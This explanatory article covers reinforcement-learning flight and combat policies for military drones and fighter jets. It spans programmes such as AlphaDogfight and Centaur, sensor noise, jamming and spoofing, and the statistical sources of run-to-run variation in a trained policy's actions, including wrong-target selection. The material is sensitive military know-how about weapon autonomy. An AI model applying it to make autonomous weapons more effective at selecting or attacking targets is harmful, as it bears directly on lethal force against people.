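# Reinforcement-learning drones under sensor noise and electronic warfare: why the same scenario can produce different actions

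## What is a reinforcement-learning drone, and which combat drones use one?

A reinforcement-learning drone is an uncrewed aircraft that takes at least some of its actions from a policy, a function learned by trial and error that maps the aircraft's observations to actions. Engineers write a scoring rule rather than the rules of behaviour, run the policy in a simulator, and let an algorithm adjust it until its scores rise.

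Armed forces and arms companies have applied reinforcement learning mostly to air combat. The best-documented examples have flown simulated jets or real fighters with a safety pilot in the cockpit, so they are not drones in the everyday sense. But their developers intend the same technology for uncrewed aircraft, and much of the public evidence about it comes from their tests. A learned policy acts on sensor readings, which contain errors, and in war an opponent adds more on purpose, so two missions with the same scenario can produce different actions.

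### How a policy learns

Suppose a small interceptor drone has to catch a reconnaissance drone. The state is the true situation, including both aircraft's positions and speeds, the wind, the remaining battery charge and what the other drone is about to do. The interceptor receives only an observation, which is never as complete as the state and might consist of its own estimated position and speed, its tilt, and the direction in which its camera sees the target. Fifty times a second, the policy turns the latest observation into an action, here a speed for each of the four rotors. The designer also defines a reward, a number that the simulator computes after each step. The reward might be 100 points for coming within two metres of the target, minus 100 for a crash, and a small deduction for every second that passes.

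Pierron and Lahire (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, set out the usual formal version, the Markov decision process. At step t the system is in state sₜ, the drone takes action aₜ, the system moves to state sₜ₊₁, and the drone collects reward rₜ. Training looks for the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

E is the average over all random outcomes, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and fifty decisions a second, a reward one second away keeps about 61% of its value and a reward ten seconds away keeps less than 1%. Training with that setting therefore gives an interceptor almost no reward for climbing now to get a better attack ten seconds later.

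The basic formulation assumes that the policy receives the full state. If it receives only an observation, the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, and one reading may fit several situations. Some designers therefore give the policy a memory so that it can combine readings over time.

In most current work, the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Early in training, the weights are close to random and the simulated drone crashes. After each batch of attempts, the algorithm compares the results of the drone's actions with predicted results, then adjusts the weights to make the actions that did better than predicted more likely. Two common algorithms are proximal policy optimisation, which limits the size of each adjustment to keep learning stable, and soft actor-critic, which adds a bonus for varied choices.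 Trainers often start with easy tasks and move to harder ones, or have the policy fight copies of itself (self-play).

Training takes a lot of simulated flying. Pierron and Lahire describe the training of Lockheed Martin's entry in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated dogfighting contest run by the US military research agency DARPA. The low-level manoeuvring policies took nearly a month to train on a cloud machine with 64 processors and eight graphics chips.

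Developers normally freeze the weights before deployment. The aircraft can still change its actions in response to new observations, but it no longer learns from them. DIGIT reported that the winning agent in the AlphaDogfight final was not allowed to learn during the match, while its human opponent changed tactics and survived longer from round to round.

### Three layers of control

A learned policy can do very different jobs on an aircraft, and "AI-flown" covers all of them.

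| Layer | What the policy receives | What the policy commands |
|---|---|---|
| Motor control | Attitude, rotation rates, airspeed; in a dogfight, also the opponent's relative position | Elevator, ailerons, rudder and throttle, or rotor speeds on a quadcopter |
| Navigation | Own position and velocity, the next waypoint, obstacles | Heading, altitude and speed, which an autopilot carries out |
| Tactical choice | Tracks of friendly and hostile aircraft, remaining weapons, radar and missile warnings | A manoeuvre or mode, such as attack, evade or fire |

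Real designs often merge or stack these layers. In a study reviewed by Pierron and Lahire, De Marco and colleagues merged navigation with motor control by training a single network to fly a simulated F-16 through random waypoints by moving the control surfaces directly. Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight team trained three manoeuvring policies, labelled aggressive, conservative and control zone, and a fourth policy that chose among them at every time step. In Piao and colleagues' system for long-range combat, a learned policy chose the heading, vertical manoeuvre, speed and g-force, and a separate controller flew the aircraft.

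The layer at which a policy acts affects how its errors reach the aircraft. An autopilot underneath a tactical policy can limit a command that would stall the aircraft, but nothing limits a motor-control policy's commands unless engineers add a safeguard. Pierron and Lahire find that direct control is more realistic, but with less stable training and more sensitivity to observation quality.

### Sensors, noise, jamming and spoofing

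Five sources supply most of what a combat drone can observe. A satellite-navigation receiver computes position from the arrival times of signals from satellites such as those of GPS. These signals are so weak on arrival that a transmitter on the ground can overpower them. Inertial sensors measure the aircraft's acceleration and rotation without an outside signal, but the position calculated from them drifts as small errors add up. A camera shows an object's appearance and direction but works poorly in fog, glare or darkness. Radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes to measure range and closing speed. The data link, a radio connection to an operator or other aircraft, carries commands, video and sometimes the positions of targets that the drone cannot detect.

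Sensor noise is measurement error that no opponent has deliberately caused, such as the scatter of a metre or two in successive satellite fixes. Electronic warfare is the use of radio and other electromagnetic signals to block, degrade or deceive an opponent's sensors and communication links. One form, jamming, drowns out a signal so that the receiver gets little or nothing, which may leave the interceptor with no satellite position. Another, spoofing, sends a false signal that the receiver treats as real. The interceptor may then have a steady position that is two kilometres wrong, and the reading may look normal.

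Many air-combat policies are trained with little simulated sensor noise or electronic warfare. Pierron and Lahire list 22 studies, 11 of which do not model radar. Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight team gave its agents the full state, including information about the opponent. Other simulations are closer to flight conditions. Bae and colleagues simulated a forward-facing radar with noise that grows with distance, and Kong and colleagues limited radar to 20 nautical miles and communication between teammates to 6,000 feet. Open research can model military radars only to a limited extent because their performance is usually classified.

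### Systems known to use reinforcement learning

The best-known result comes from AlphaDogfight. In August 2020, an agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, defeated the agents of seven other companies and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). Johns Hopkins APL, which hosted the final, gives the same winner and score, but Pierron and Lahire credit Lockheed Martin's agent, the runner-up, with a 5–0 win over an instructor pilot.

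DARPA's account does not give the training method, but Benjamin Bell, an engineer at Heron, said in a public question session covered by Aviation Today (2020) that his team had used only reinforcement learning. Aviation Week reported that Heron said it had used at least four billion training examples. Heron's Brett Darcey told Janes that the learning was end to end and included control of the aircraft, so the policy operated at the motor-control layer as well as the tactical one.

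The rules allowed only the nose cannon, and DARPA's programme manager spoke of a "limited environment". The result shows that a learned policy can outfly a skilled pilot at close range in a simulator. It doesn't show how the same policy would perform with a faulty radar or under jamming.

DARPA then moved from simulators to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. In December 2022, EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory flew different software on it, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). DARPA called all the software "AI agents" but did not disclose how each team had trained its own.

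Shield AI, which has since bought Heron, has been more specific about its part. Shield AI (2024) described the software on a flight with the Secretary of the Air Force aboard as based on reinforcement learning. *Autonomy for the World*, a later company case study, qualifies this by saying that Shield AI used reinforcement learning "where appropriate", alongside other techniques. The company ran millions of simulated dogfights a day and matched its best agents against increasingly strong opponents. The X-62A therefore counts as a reinforcement-learning aircraft when it carries Shield AI's software, but not necessarily when it carries other software.

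It is unclear whether Lockheed Martin's own X-62A project uses reinforcement learning, because the company does not name its training method. The project's agents learned to evade missiles over billions of simulated missions, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026), and practice on that scale would suit reinforcement learning.

DARPA and the US Air Force began flying F-16s under AI control in 2026, but the announcement (DARPA, 2026) also does not describe how the agent had learned. DARPA declined to tell Aerospace America which contractors had built the agents. The programme is relevant to drones because DARPA plans to transfer the software from crewed F-16s to an uncrewed combat aircraft, according to its *AIR* page.

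In Europe the clearest case is Centaur, an air-combat agent from the German company Helsing. Helsing (2024) said that Centaur combines large-scale reinforcement learning with foundation models (large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks), and that the company intended it for existing jets and future uncrewed wingmen. Helsing (2025) said that Centaur learned through self-play reinforcement learning and had manoeuvred a Saab Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea with a safety pilot on board. Centaur took its inputs from the jet's own sensors and gave the pilot cues to fire, so it worked at the tactical layer as well as manoeuvring the aircraft. Army Recognition reported that it trained for more than 500,000 simulated flight hours. Helsing itself claims that Centaur performs at human level. Helsing's HX-2 strike drone is a separate product, and Centaur's training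 is not evidence of how the HX-2 was trained.

Claims about Hivemind, Shield AI's autonomy software, need similar care because the name covers several aircraft. The oldest is Nova, a small quadcopter for flying inside buildings. Janes, citing the company, reports that US and allied special forces have used Nova in combat since 2018. That use began before Shield AI acquired Heron and its work on reinforcement learning for jets. Shield AI now sells Hivemind for missions without GPS or communications, and its *Hivemind* page advertises swarming and autonomous missions. Neither Nova's combat record nor these product claims show that a reinforcement-learning policy flies the company's drones in combat.

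### How strike drones in Ukraine differ

Public descriptions of AI on strike drones in Ukraine mostly concern image recognition and target lock-on. For recognition, developers train a neural network on many labelled pictures until it can mark a tank or a vehicle in a new one. Dstl's *Developing drone technology for future warfare*, from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, describes a system of this kind for finding and identifying targets. For lock-on, an operator picks a target on the screen, tracking software follows it from frame to frame, and a guidance program steers towards it. Because the recognition network only has to identify objects, not choose actions, its training needs no reward or simulated flight.

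The Bumblebee, a drone in use in Ukraine, appears from the outside to fit this pattern. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* reports that a human selects the target and the drone can then complete the attack by itself. Ukraine's training data also suggest this pattern. Its Avengers database holds daylight and thermal images and video with more than six million detections of objects such as tanks, artillery and Shahed drones, according to the Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*. These data are suited to training a recognition network, but a reinforcement-learning policy also needs a simulator, or some other setting, in which its actions have consequences.

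A drone that relies less on its operator was not necessarily trained with reinforcement learning. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes partial autonomy, in which human oversight is still critical in decisions to engage. But Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose targets when Russian jamming cuts off the operator.

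Russia's V2U appears to have no operator link. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites Ukrainian examinations of intercepted drones, which found no components for operator control and enough onboard computing for perception and decision software. In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone reportedly killed three Ukrainian civilians, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). A missing radio and independent target selection are evidence of autonomy, but the developers could have used reinforcement learning, labelled images, hand-written rules or some mixture to achieve it.

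### What onboard autonomy can deliver under jamming

A drone that loses its data link has to rely on its onboard computer. The AI-policy institute GovAI found in *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* that general-purpose models, the large systems that can handle many kinds of task, do not yet match human drone operators. Small, narrow models respond quickly but cannot handle many complex battlefield decisions. Large models can reason about context, but they have not performed reliably under changing conditions and are too slow for many drone tasks. Running a large model on a distant server avoids the weight and power limits of a small drone, but the drone then depends on a link that an enemy can jam.

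Measurements on small computers support the point about speed. In *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026), the fastest generative model on a drone-class board took about four seconds per decision, and another took about seventeen. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 80 metres in four seconds. Such a delay may be tolerable for the occasional mission decisions the models were meant to make, but it would make them useless for motor control. *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026) tested vision-language models, which interpret both images and text, as navigation assistants. One with 11 billion weights succeeded in every cloud run, but its average delay rose to 31.4 seconds on a small graphics processor of the kind used on board drones. A model with 1.8 billion weights reached 80% mission success on the weaker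 hardware, while a separate fast control loop kept the aircraft stable.

Reinforcement-learning policies for flight control are among the smallest and narrowest systems in this range. They can be small enough to act many times a second without a communications link, and they have learned only the task they were trained on in simulation. GovAI's findings concern general-purpose AI, so they apply to these policies only by comparison.

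GovAI expects that, if current trends hold, it will take at least one to three years before models as capable as today's frontier systems fit on board most drones. It adds that a model that fits on board will not necessarily be effective in combat. It advises the US military to keep training large numbers of drone pilots for the foreseeable future and to build tests of autonomous systems under harsh real-world conditions.

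## Why can the same tactical scenario produce different actions?

Two runs can match a scenario's script in every detail and still give the policy different inputs, because no description of a tactical situation covers the full state. For the interceptor in the earlier example, the script might place the reconnaissance drone 800 metres ahead, at the same altitude, flying north in a light westerly wind. The interceptor's software estimates the range at 803.2 metres on one run and 797.6 on another. Between the runs, the wind has shifted a little and the battery has lost some charge. These differences change the numbers the network receives, even though a human observer would call the situation the same.

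*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) uses the related terms "scenario" and "situation" for testing self-driving cars. A scenario is a development over time from one scene to another, which testers can specify with a few parameters. A situation is the set of conditions that determine behaviour at a particular moment. A tester can therefore repeat a scenario without repeating the situations within it.

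Apart from the computer's arithmetic, a policy's action depends on four things:

action = f(o, m, u, w)

Here o is the latest observation, m is the policy's memory of earlier observations, u is any random number the policy draws, and w is the weights. If all four match, and the computer does the same arithmetic in the same order, the action will match too. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) give an example from the Atari game Breakout in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In a version of the game with no randomness, a policy that always takes its highest-scoring action played the same game in all 100 attempts. They had to start each game from a different position to get any variety in their tests.

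When a drone acts differently on a second run, then, at least one of these inputs or the arithmetic has changed.

### Random draws by the policy

A stochastic policy gives probabilities for actions and draws one at random. Many training algorithms produce policies of this kind, because a learner that always repeats its current favourite never finds out whether another action is better. One common way to turn scores into probabilities is the Boltzmann formula, which Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use in their analysis:

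P(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(b)/α)

Q(a) is the score of action a, an estimate of the total future reward after taking it. The sum runs over all available actions b. The temperature, α, sets how random the policy is.

Suppose the interceptor can break left, with a score of 1.0, or right, with a score of 0.6. At a temperature of 1:

P(left) = e^1.0 / (e^1.0 + e^0.6) = 2.718 / (2.718 + 1.822) ≈ 0.60

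The policy turns left about 60% of the time and right about 40%, even if every sensor reading is identical. Two runs therefore make the same choice 52% of the time. If the policy made ten such choices in a row with the same scores, two runs would match on all ten about once in 700 tries. At a temperature of 0.1, it would turn left 98% of the time with the same scores.

After training, developers can switch off the random draw so that the policy always takes its most probable action. This removes u as a cause of different actions, but the other causes remain.

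### Observation error near a boundary

A policy with no randomness of its own can still act differently if sensor noise carries the observation across a boundary between two actions. Take a rule that turns left if the measured sideways offset to the target is positive and right if it is negative. The true offset is 3 metres, so left is correct. The measurement error follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 metres. The drone turns the wrong way whenever the error is below −3 metres:

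P(wrong turn) = P(error < −3) = Φ(−3/5) = Φ(−0.6) ≈ 0.27

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The drone turns right in about 27% of runs.

The share of wrong turns depends heavily on the distance from the boundary. It falls to about 2% at a true offset of 10 metres, while at an offset of zero both choices are equally likely. Averaging four independent readings would halve the standard deviation and cut the 27% to about 12%. Averaging successive satellite fixes usually helps less, because they tend to share much of their error.

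The rule in the example has one boundary, which an engineer chose, while a neural network can have many in places that nobody chose. If a policy's output is continuous, such as a turn rate, a small error usually changes the turn only slightly. But when there is an obstacle ahead, that slight change can determine which side the drone passes on. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025), a study of drone obstacle avoidance in simulation, the drone sometimes took different paths around the obstacles in repeated runs of the same test. In borderline cases it passed a test on some runs and failed it on others. The study attributes this to randomness in many components, including sensors, planning software and the simulator. The same randomness can also affect a drone that follows hand-written rules.

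### Memory and the reactions of others

A policy with a memory can respond differently to the same observation. Suppose an interceptor's target disappears behind a building. In one run, the interceptor's camera last showed the target turning left, and in another it showed the target flying straight. The next image in both runs is the same blank wall, but the interceptor may search in different places because its memory differs.

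In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) tested Dreamer V3, a learning system with this kind of memory, on simulated robots. At each step, one network updates the memory using its previous contents and the latest action, and the policy then acts on the updated memory and an encoding of the new observation. To reproduce a single decision, an investigator needs a copy of the memory at that moment or the complete sequence of inputs since the system started.

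Other aircraft and people add variation that no script can fully control, as the human pilot's changing tactics did in the AlphaDogfight final. They also react to the drone's actions. If the interceptor turns left, its target may dive, which changes what the interceptor observes next. Engineers call this cycle of action, state and new observation a closed loop. Over many cycles, a very small difference can grow into a large one.

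### Timing, message order and arithmetic

A drone's computer runs several programs at once. One might process camera images, another might estimate position, and a third might run the policy. The policy uses the latest target position available when it reads its inputs, so if a new position arrives a millisecond too late, the policy uses the previous one. With a camera that reports fifty times a second and a closing speed of 40 metres a second, the two positions differ by 80 centimetres.

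Sandia National Laboratories' *Teaching drones to play tag* describes many small communication delays of this sort, absent from the simulation, that appeared when engineers moved a reinforcement-learning policy to small quadcopters. The engineers also had trouble modelling how a draining battery affects rotor speed and the wind that one drone creates for another.

In simulation, identical test inputs can also produce different paths and different failures. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) attributes this, in a system with a neural-network controller, to the combined effects of the physics engine, floating-point calculation, event scheduling, image processing, changes in the controller's running time, and message delays in ROS, a widely used set of software for connecting a robot's programs.

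Computers usually handle fractions with floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can affect the result. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chance and colleagues point out that the same program on the same hardware makes the same rounding error every time, so rounding alone does not cause random behaviour. The results vary when the order of execution varies, as it can on a graphics processor, which splits a long sum among many small units that may finish in a different order on each run. A difference in the sixteenth digit will rarely change an action, but it can if two actions have almost equal scores or if later calculations enlarge the difference.

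Chance and colleagues measured the combined effect in CARLA, a driving simulator built on a game engine. They gave cars and pedestrians fixed routes, with no learned policy, and ran each scenario 1,000 times. In the worst case, a car deviated from its average path by 59 centimetres after hitting a pedestrian. When they kept the computer's load at or below 75% and ignored everything after a collision, the deviation stayed under 1 centimetre, which they considered acceptable.

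Rare deviations are easy to miss. In an early test, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three were off by more than about 10 centimetres. At that rate, a tester who made 100 runs would have a 74% chance of seeing no deviation.

### What a fixed seed or a replay can remove

Engineers have two main ways to investigate why two runs differed. They can fix the random seed, the number that determines the sequence a random-number generator produces. Or they can record the policy's inputs during a run and feed them to it again.

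*Stochastic High Fidelity Simulation and Scenarios for Testing* (2021) describes simulated flights of a fixed-wing aircraft without satellite navigation. Each flight has one seed, which generates seventeen more, always in the same order. These seeds drive the random processes in the simulator's modules, including the camera. An engineer can repeat any flight by entering its original seed again.

| Cause of a different action | Does fixing the seed remove it? | Does replaying logged inputs remove it? |
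|---|---|---|
| Random draw by a stochastic policy | Yes | Only with the same draws |
| Simulated sensor noise | Yes | Yes |
| Real sensor noise, wind or battery charge | No | Yes |
| Memory of earlier observations | Yes, if the whole simulated run repeats | Yes, if the replay starts with the same memory |
| Reactions of other agents | Only for simulated agents that use the seed | Yes |
| Message timing and order | No, unless the simulator also controls timing | Yes, if the log shows what the policy received at each step |
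| Different processor or order of arithmetic | No | No |
| Retrained or updated weights | No | No |

Neither tool helps when the weights or the arithmetic have changed. The investigator then needs the original weights, the original type of processor, and software that always performs operations in the same order.

A replay also breaks the closed loop. Suppose the interceptor turned right in flight but turns left in the replay. The next logged observation still shows the result of the right turn, so from that point the inputs no longer match the replayed actions. A replay can help explain a single decision, but it can't show how the flight would have gone after a different one.

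### How much does one trained policy vary?

Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, measured how much the scores of individual policies varied on five Atari games. For each combination of game and training algorithm, they trained ten policies and had each one play 100 games after training. On Breakout, the scores with one algorithm covered almost the whole range possible in the first level. On Q*bert, the scores with a different algorithm formed two separate clusters, and the average of 2,425 points was among the least common results.

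A drone's average miss distance can mislead in the same way. If an interceptor passes within a metre of its target in half its flights and misses by 21 metres in the other half, its average miss is about 11 metres, a distance that may never occur.

Flageat, Lim and Cully (*Beyond Expected Return*, 2023) compared sources of noise on two simulated walking robots. They ran each trained policy 256 times with random action choice switched off, so any variation came from other sources. They measured spread as the median distance between a run's total reward and the policy's median. On a four-legged robot called Ant, policies trained with soft actor-critic had a spread of 1.7 points when the only randomness came from the basic task, mainly from varied starting states. Adding observation noise raised the spread to 56 points. For TD3, an algorithm that trains policies without random action choice,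 the spread rose from 0.7 to 144 points.

These policies had trained with the same type and level of noise used in the test. The effect was smaller on the other robot, HalfCheetah, where observation noise raised the spread from 151 to 280 points for soft actor-critic. The same level of noise can cause different amounts of variation depending on the task as well as the policy.

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports similar evidence from frozen policies on a low-cost robot arm. Researchers ran the same policy twice on the same ten placements of an object, and did this twelve times. The result for any single placement was only weakly repeatable. These policies had learned from human demonstrations rather than rewards, but that affects only how they got their weights. Once the weights are frozen, camera noise and small mechanical differences can change the actions of either kind of policy.

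None of these experiments involved a combat drone, so their numbers should not be used to estimate how often such a drone would change its action. The experiments do show that one successful run is weak evidence of how the next will go, even when the policy has not changed.

### How much do training runs differ?

Two drones of the same model may have different neural-network weights because one has been updated or because the manufacturer has retrained the policy. The new policy can differ noticeably even if the engineers change only the training seed. The seed affects the initial weights, the actions the learner tries, and the order in which it learns from its experience. An early difference changes what the learner experiences next, which changes what it learns.

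Nagarajan and colleagues used the game Breakout to test these influences separately. They trained groups of five networks and let one source of randomness vary in each group. When they controlled every source, all five networks finished with identical results. For each of the other groups, the table gives the standard deviation of the final scores as a share of the group's average.

| The only source of randomness | Spread of final scores |
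|---|---|
| Initial weights | 44% |
| The game itself | 38% |
| Actions tried during training | 17% |
| Order of arithmetic on the graphics processor | 12% |
| Selection of past experience to learn from | 7% |

The ranking is only approximate because each group had just five networks. Nagarajan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the effects of initial weights and of the actions tried. The graphics-processor result is still striking because those five networks had the same seeds and differed only through tiny rounding errors. The errors changed no actions for tens of thousands of steps, but then the learners' experiences diverged. The same fully controlled program also produced different learning curves on two different machines.

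*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) had already shown that random seeds could distort comparisons between algorithms. The researchers trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five. The difference between the groups' average results was statistically significant (p = 0.0016), so the two groups could have been mistaken for different methods.

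Newer algorithms have reduced the problem but not removed it. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made 100 training runs on each of dozens of simulated control tasks. About 30% of the runs with proximal policy optimisation failed on one task, swinging up a pendulum. To compare algorithms, they left out the worst 5% and best 5% of runs and measured the range of the rest as a share of the possible score. Across 21 tasks that all four algorithms could learn at least partly, the average range near the end of training was 33% for proximal policy optimisation and 25% for soft actor-critic. It was 11% for TD-MPC, which learns a model of the task and uses it to plan ahead, and 17% for its successor, TD-MPC2.

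In the same study, Tanaka and Mahmood trained image classifiers with supervised learning, and the range never exceeded 5%. The comparison is rough because those classifiers handled small benchmark images, but it suggests that retraining a control policy may change its performance more than retraining the kind of recognition network that many strike drones in Ukraine appear to use.

A manufacturer can train many policies and keep the best one. Clary and colleagues warn that this can favour a policy whose scores vary widely, because such a policy is more likely to produce an unusually good result. They recommend retesting the chosen policy before trusting its score. Researchers often don't even train several policies. *SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, judged that 44 of the studies it covered (two-thirds) had paid too little attention to variation between training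 runs.

Policies that score equally well can also behave differently. Hussing and colleagues trained policies on 18 simulated tasks with ten seeds each. Both of their standard algorithms scored well, but policies from different seeds chose very different actions. In one example, three policies controlled a running robot from the same starting position. One began with a small hop, another walked first, and the third made a medium-sized hop followed by a larger jump.

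Under the Boltzmann formula, lowering the temperature can make each policy more repeatable while making two separately trained policies less alike. Suppose one training run gives breaking left a score of 1.0 and breaking right 0.6, while a second run learns the reverse. At a temperature of 1, the first policy goes left 60% of the time and the second 40%. At a temperature of 0.1, the first goes left 98% of the time and the second 2%.

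Hussing and colleagues used the same relationship to make policies more similar. Their method trains two score estimates in parallel and raises the temperature wherever the estimates differ, on the theory that separate training runs would differ there too. It reduced the measured difference between policies by a factor of about 100. Performance did not fall with a well-chosen setting, but the strictest settings reduced it by about 5% with one algorithm and more than 10% with the other.

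### When randomness is useful

In pursuit and evasion, the best strategy may be random, because an opponent can exploit a predictable drone. For example, an evader can pass a defended building on the left or the right, and a pursuer must commit to one side. The table gives the evader's chance of being caught.

| | Pursuer covers left | Pursuer covers right |
|---|---|---|
| Evader goes left | 60% | 20% |
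| Evader goes right | 20% | 80% |

A pursuer can learn to catch an evader 60% of the time if the evader always goes left, and 80% of the time if it always goes right. If the pursuer covers the wrong side, it catches the evader 20% of the time. Suppose the evader goes left with probability p. Its chance of capture is then 0.6p + 0.2(1 − p) if the pursuer covers left and 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p) if the pursuer covers right. At p = 0.6, both are 44%. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. An evader that uses it will act differently in the same scenario, so a test that requires identical behaviour would penalise it, even though it is caught less often than an evader that always goes the same way.

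A Sandia drone experiment shows that a learned opponent can exploit a fixed rule. Two pursuers defended a base using proportional navigation, a fixed steering rule for intercepting a target. Sandia used reinforcement learning to train two evaders to cooperate, and they learned to make the pursuers crash into each other. Engineers then flew the learned behaviour on real drones about nine centimetres wide. The experiment doesn't show that pursuers acting randomly would have done better, since these pursuers may have failed because they did not coordinate with each other.

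The argument for mixed strategies assumes an opponent who can learn the drone's habits or work them out in advance. Against a pursuer that always covered the left, the evader should go right every time. The probabilities also have to be correct. If the evader chose each side half the time, a pursuer that covered the right would catch it 50% of the time instead of 44%.

Accidental variation is a poor substitute for deliberate randomization. Sensor noise changes a drone's actions at rates that depend on how close its observations are to a decision boundary, and nobody has set those rates to suit the contest. An opponent may also be able to influence the noise. The randomness a policy uses to explore during training may have unsuitable probabilities too, because designers often set its level to improve learning.

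Deliberate randomness is also easier to investigate. A drone can generate its random numbers from a secret seed and store the seed in its flight log. An engineer can then use the log and the recorded inputs to reproduce a turn that the opponent couldn't predict.

Hussing and colleagues note that many tasks have several good solutions, but they leave open when developers should preserve that diversity across training runs. A fleet with several policies might be harder to exploit than a fleet with one, but engineers would have to test each policy separately.

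### Variation in manoeuvre and in attack

The case for random manoeuvres does not extend to whether a drone attacks or what it attacks. Whether an interceptor breaks left or right can vary between runs because a commander can review both manoeuvres beforehand and accept either. But if a strike drone attacks a military truck on some runs and the ambulance beside it on others, attacking the ambulance is unacceptable however rarely it happens.

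Sensor noise can make a drone act differently in the same scenario even if its attack rule contains no randomness. Suppose a drone has orders to attack the nearer of two vehicles, which are 400 and 410 metres away. It measures each range with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 10 metres. The error in the difference between the ranges has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 metres, so the drone picks the wrong vehicle with probability Φ(−10/14.1), or about 24%.

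Manoeuvre can also affect target choice indirectly. A drone that passes to the left of a building may see a different vehicle first from one that passes to the right. If its software attacks the first vehicle it recognises, an otherwise harmless difference in route will determine which vehicle it hits.

This connection can break when a human operator selects the target, as reportedly happens with the Bumblebee. A random draw in the flight policy will then affect the route and perhaps the chance of a hit, but it should not change the intended target. The drone can still hit something else if its tracking software switches to a similar object nearby.

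Designers of a drone that selects its own targets can exclude random draws from the decision to attack and require several readings first. In the example with two vehicles, averaging four independent readings of each range would cut the chance of a wrong choice from 24% to 8%. A rule against attacking when the ranges are too close to tell apart would lower that chance further, but the drone would then forgo some attacks that its orders allow.

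## How does a small difference grow during a flight?

In a closed loop, a small difference between two flights rarely stays the same size. If the flights start a centimetre apart, the policy receives slightly different observations and gives slightly different commands. Those commands can bring the paths closer together or push them further apart, and the cycle then repeats from the new gap.

If a drone is meant to fly along a straight line and its policy removes a tenth of any sideways offset at each step, the gap between two flights also shrinks by a tenth per step. After 50 steps, or one second, about half a percent of the gap is left. If the policy overcorrects so badly that the gap grows by a tenth at each step, the gap is 117 times its original size after one second.

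### The Lyapunov exponent

The maximal Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average exponential rate at which two nearly equal starting states move apart or together. If d₀ is the distance between the two states at the start and dₜ is the distance after t steps, then:

λ = lim(t→∞) lim(d₀→0) (1/t) ln(dₜ/d₀)

While the difference is small, dₜ is roughly d₀e^(λt). The growth rate can depend on the direction of the initial difference, and the maximal exponent is the fastest rate. For the drone on the straight line, λ is ln 0.9 (about −0.105 per step) when the policy corrects well and ln 1.1 (about 0.095 per step) when it overcorrects.

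Nearby paths converge if the exponent is negative and separate exponentially if it is positive. A system is chaotic if its paths separate this way but stay within a limited region, so that they keep folding back among each other. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) points out that a positive exponent alone does not prove chaos. In one of its examples, each step multiplies the state by a number greater than 1, but the state cannot leave the range from −1 to 1. A system that starts at exactly zero stays there, and one that starts anywhere else moves to one end of the range and stops. The exponent at zero is positive, but the long-run result is easy to predict from the sign of the starting state.

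At an exponent of 0.1 per step, a difference of 0.0001 grows to 1 when e^(0.1t) reaches 10,000:

t = ln(10,000) / 0.1 ≈ 92 steps

At 50 decisions a second, this takes 1.84 seconds. A sensor ten times as accurate would delay it by only 23 steps, or about half a second, because each tenfold improvement in accuracy adds the same amount of time. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses the Lyapunov time, 1/λ, as a rough limit on useful prediction. The Lyapunov time here is ten steps, or a fifth of a second, although a forecast that starts with a very small error remains useful for several times as long.

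### Chaos in simulated robots

In their 2024 experiments, Young and Pugeault measured these exponents for trained policies on seven simulated tasks. Three were simple: moving a point to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up from below. In the other four, a two-legged walker had to stand, walk or run, and a robot called Cheetah had to run. For each task, they trained policies with soft actor-critic, TD3 and Dreamer V3, using three random seeds per algorithm.

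The researchers tested every policy from 20 starting states. They made copies of each state that differed from it by 0.0001 in one dimension, followed them for 1,000 steps, and rescaled the differences every ten steps to keep them small. The simulations contained no randomness, so any separation came from the initial difference.

Soft actor-critic and TD3 had negative exponents on all three simple tasks, while Dreamer V3 had small positive ones, between 0.015 and 0.033. On the four harder tasks, all three algorithms produced chaos. Dreamer V3's average exponent for the standing walker was 0.169, enough for a difference to grow 10,000-fold in about 55 steps. When the robots took no actions, the exponent was zero on every task, so the policies' control caused the growth.

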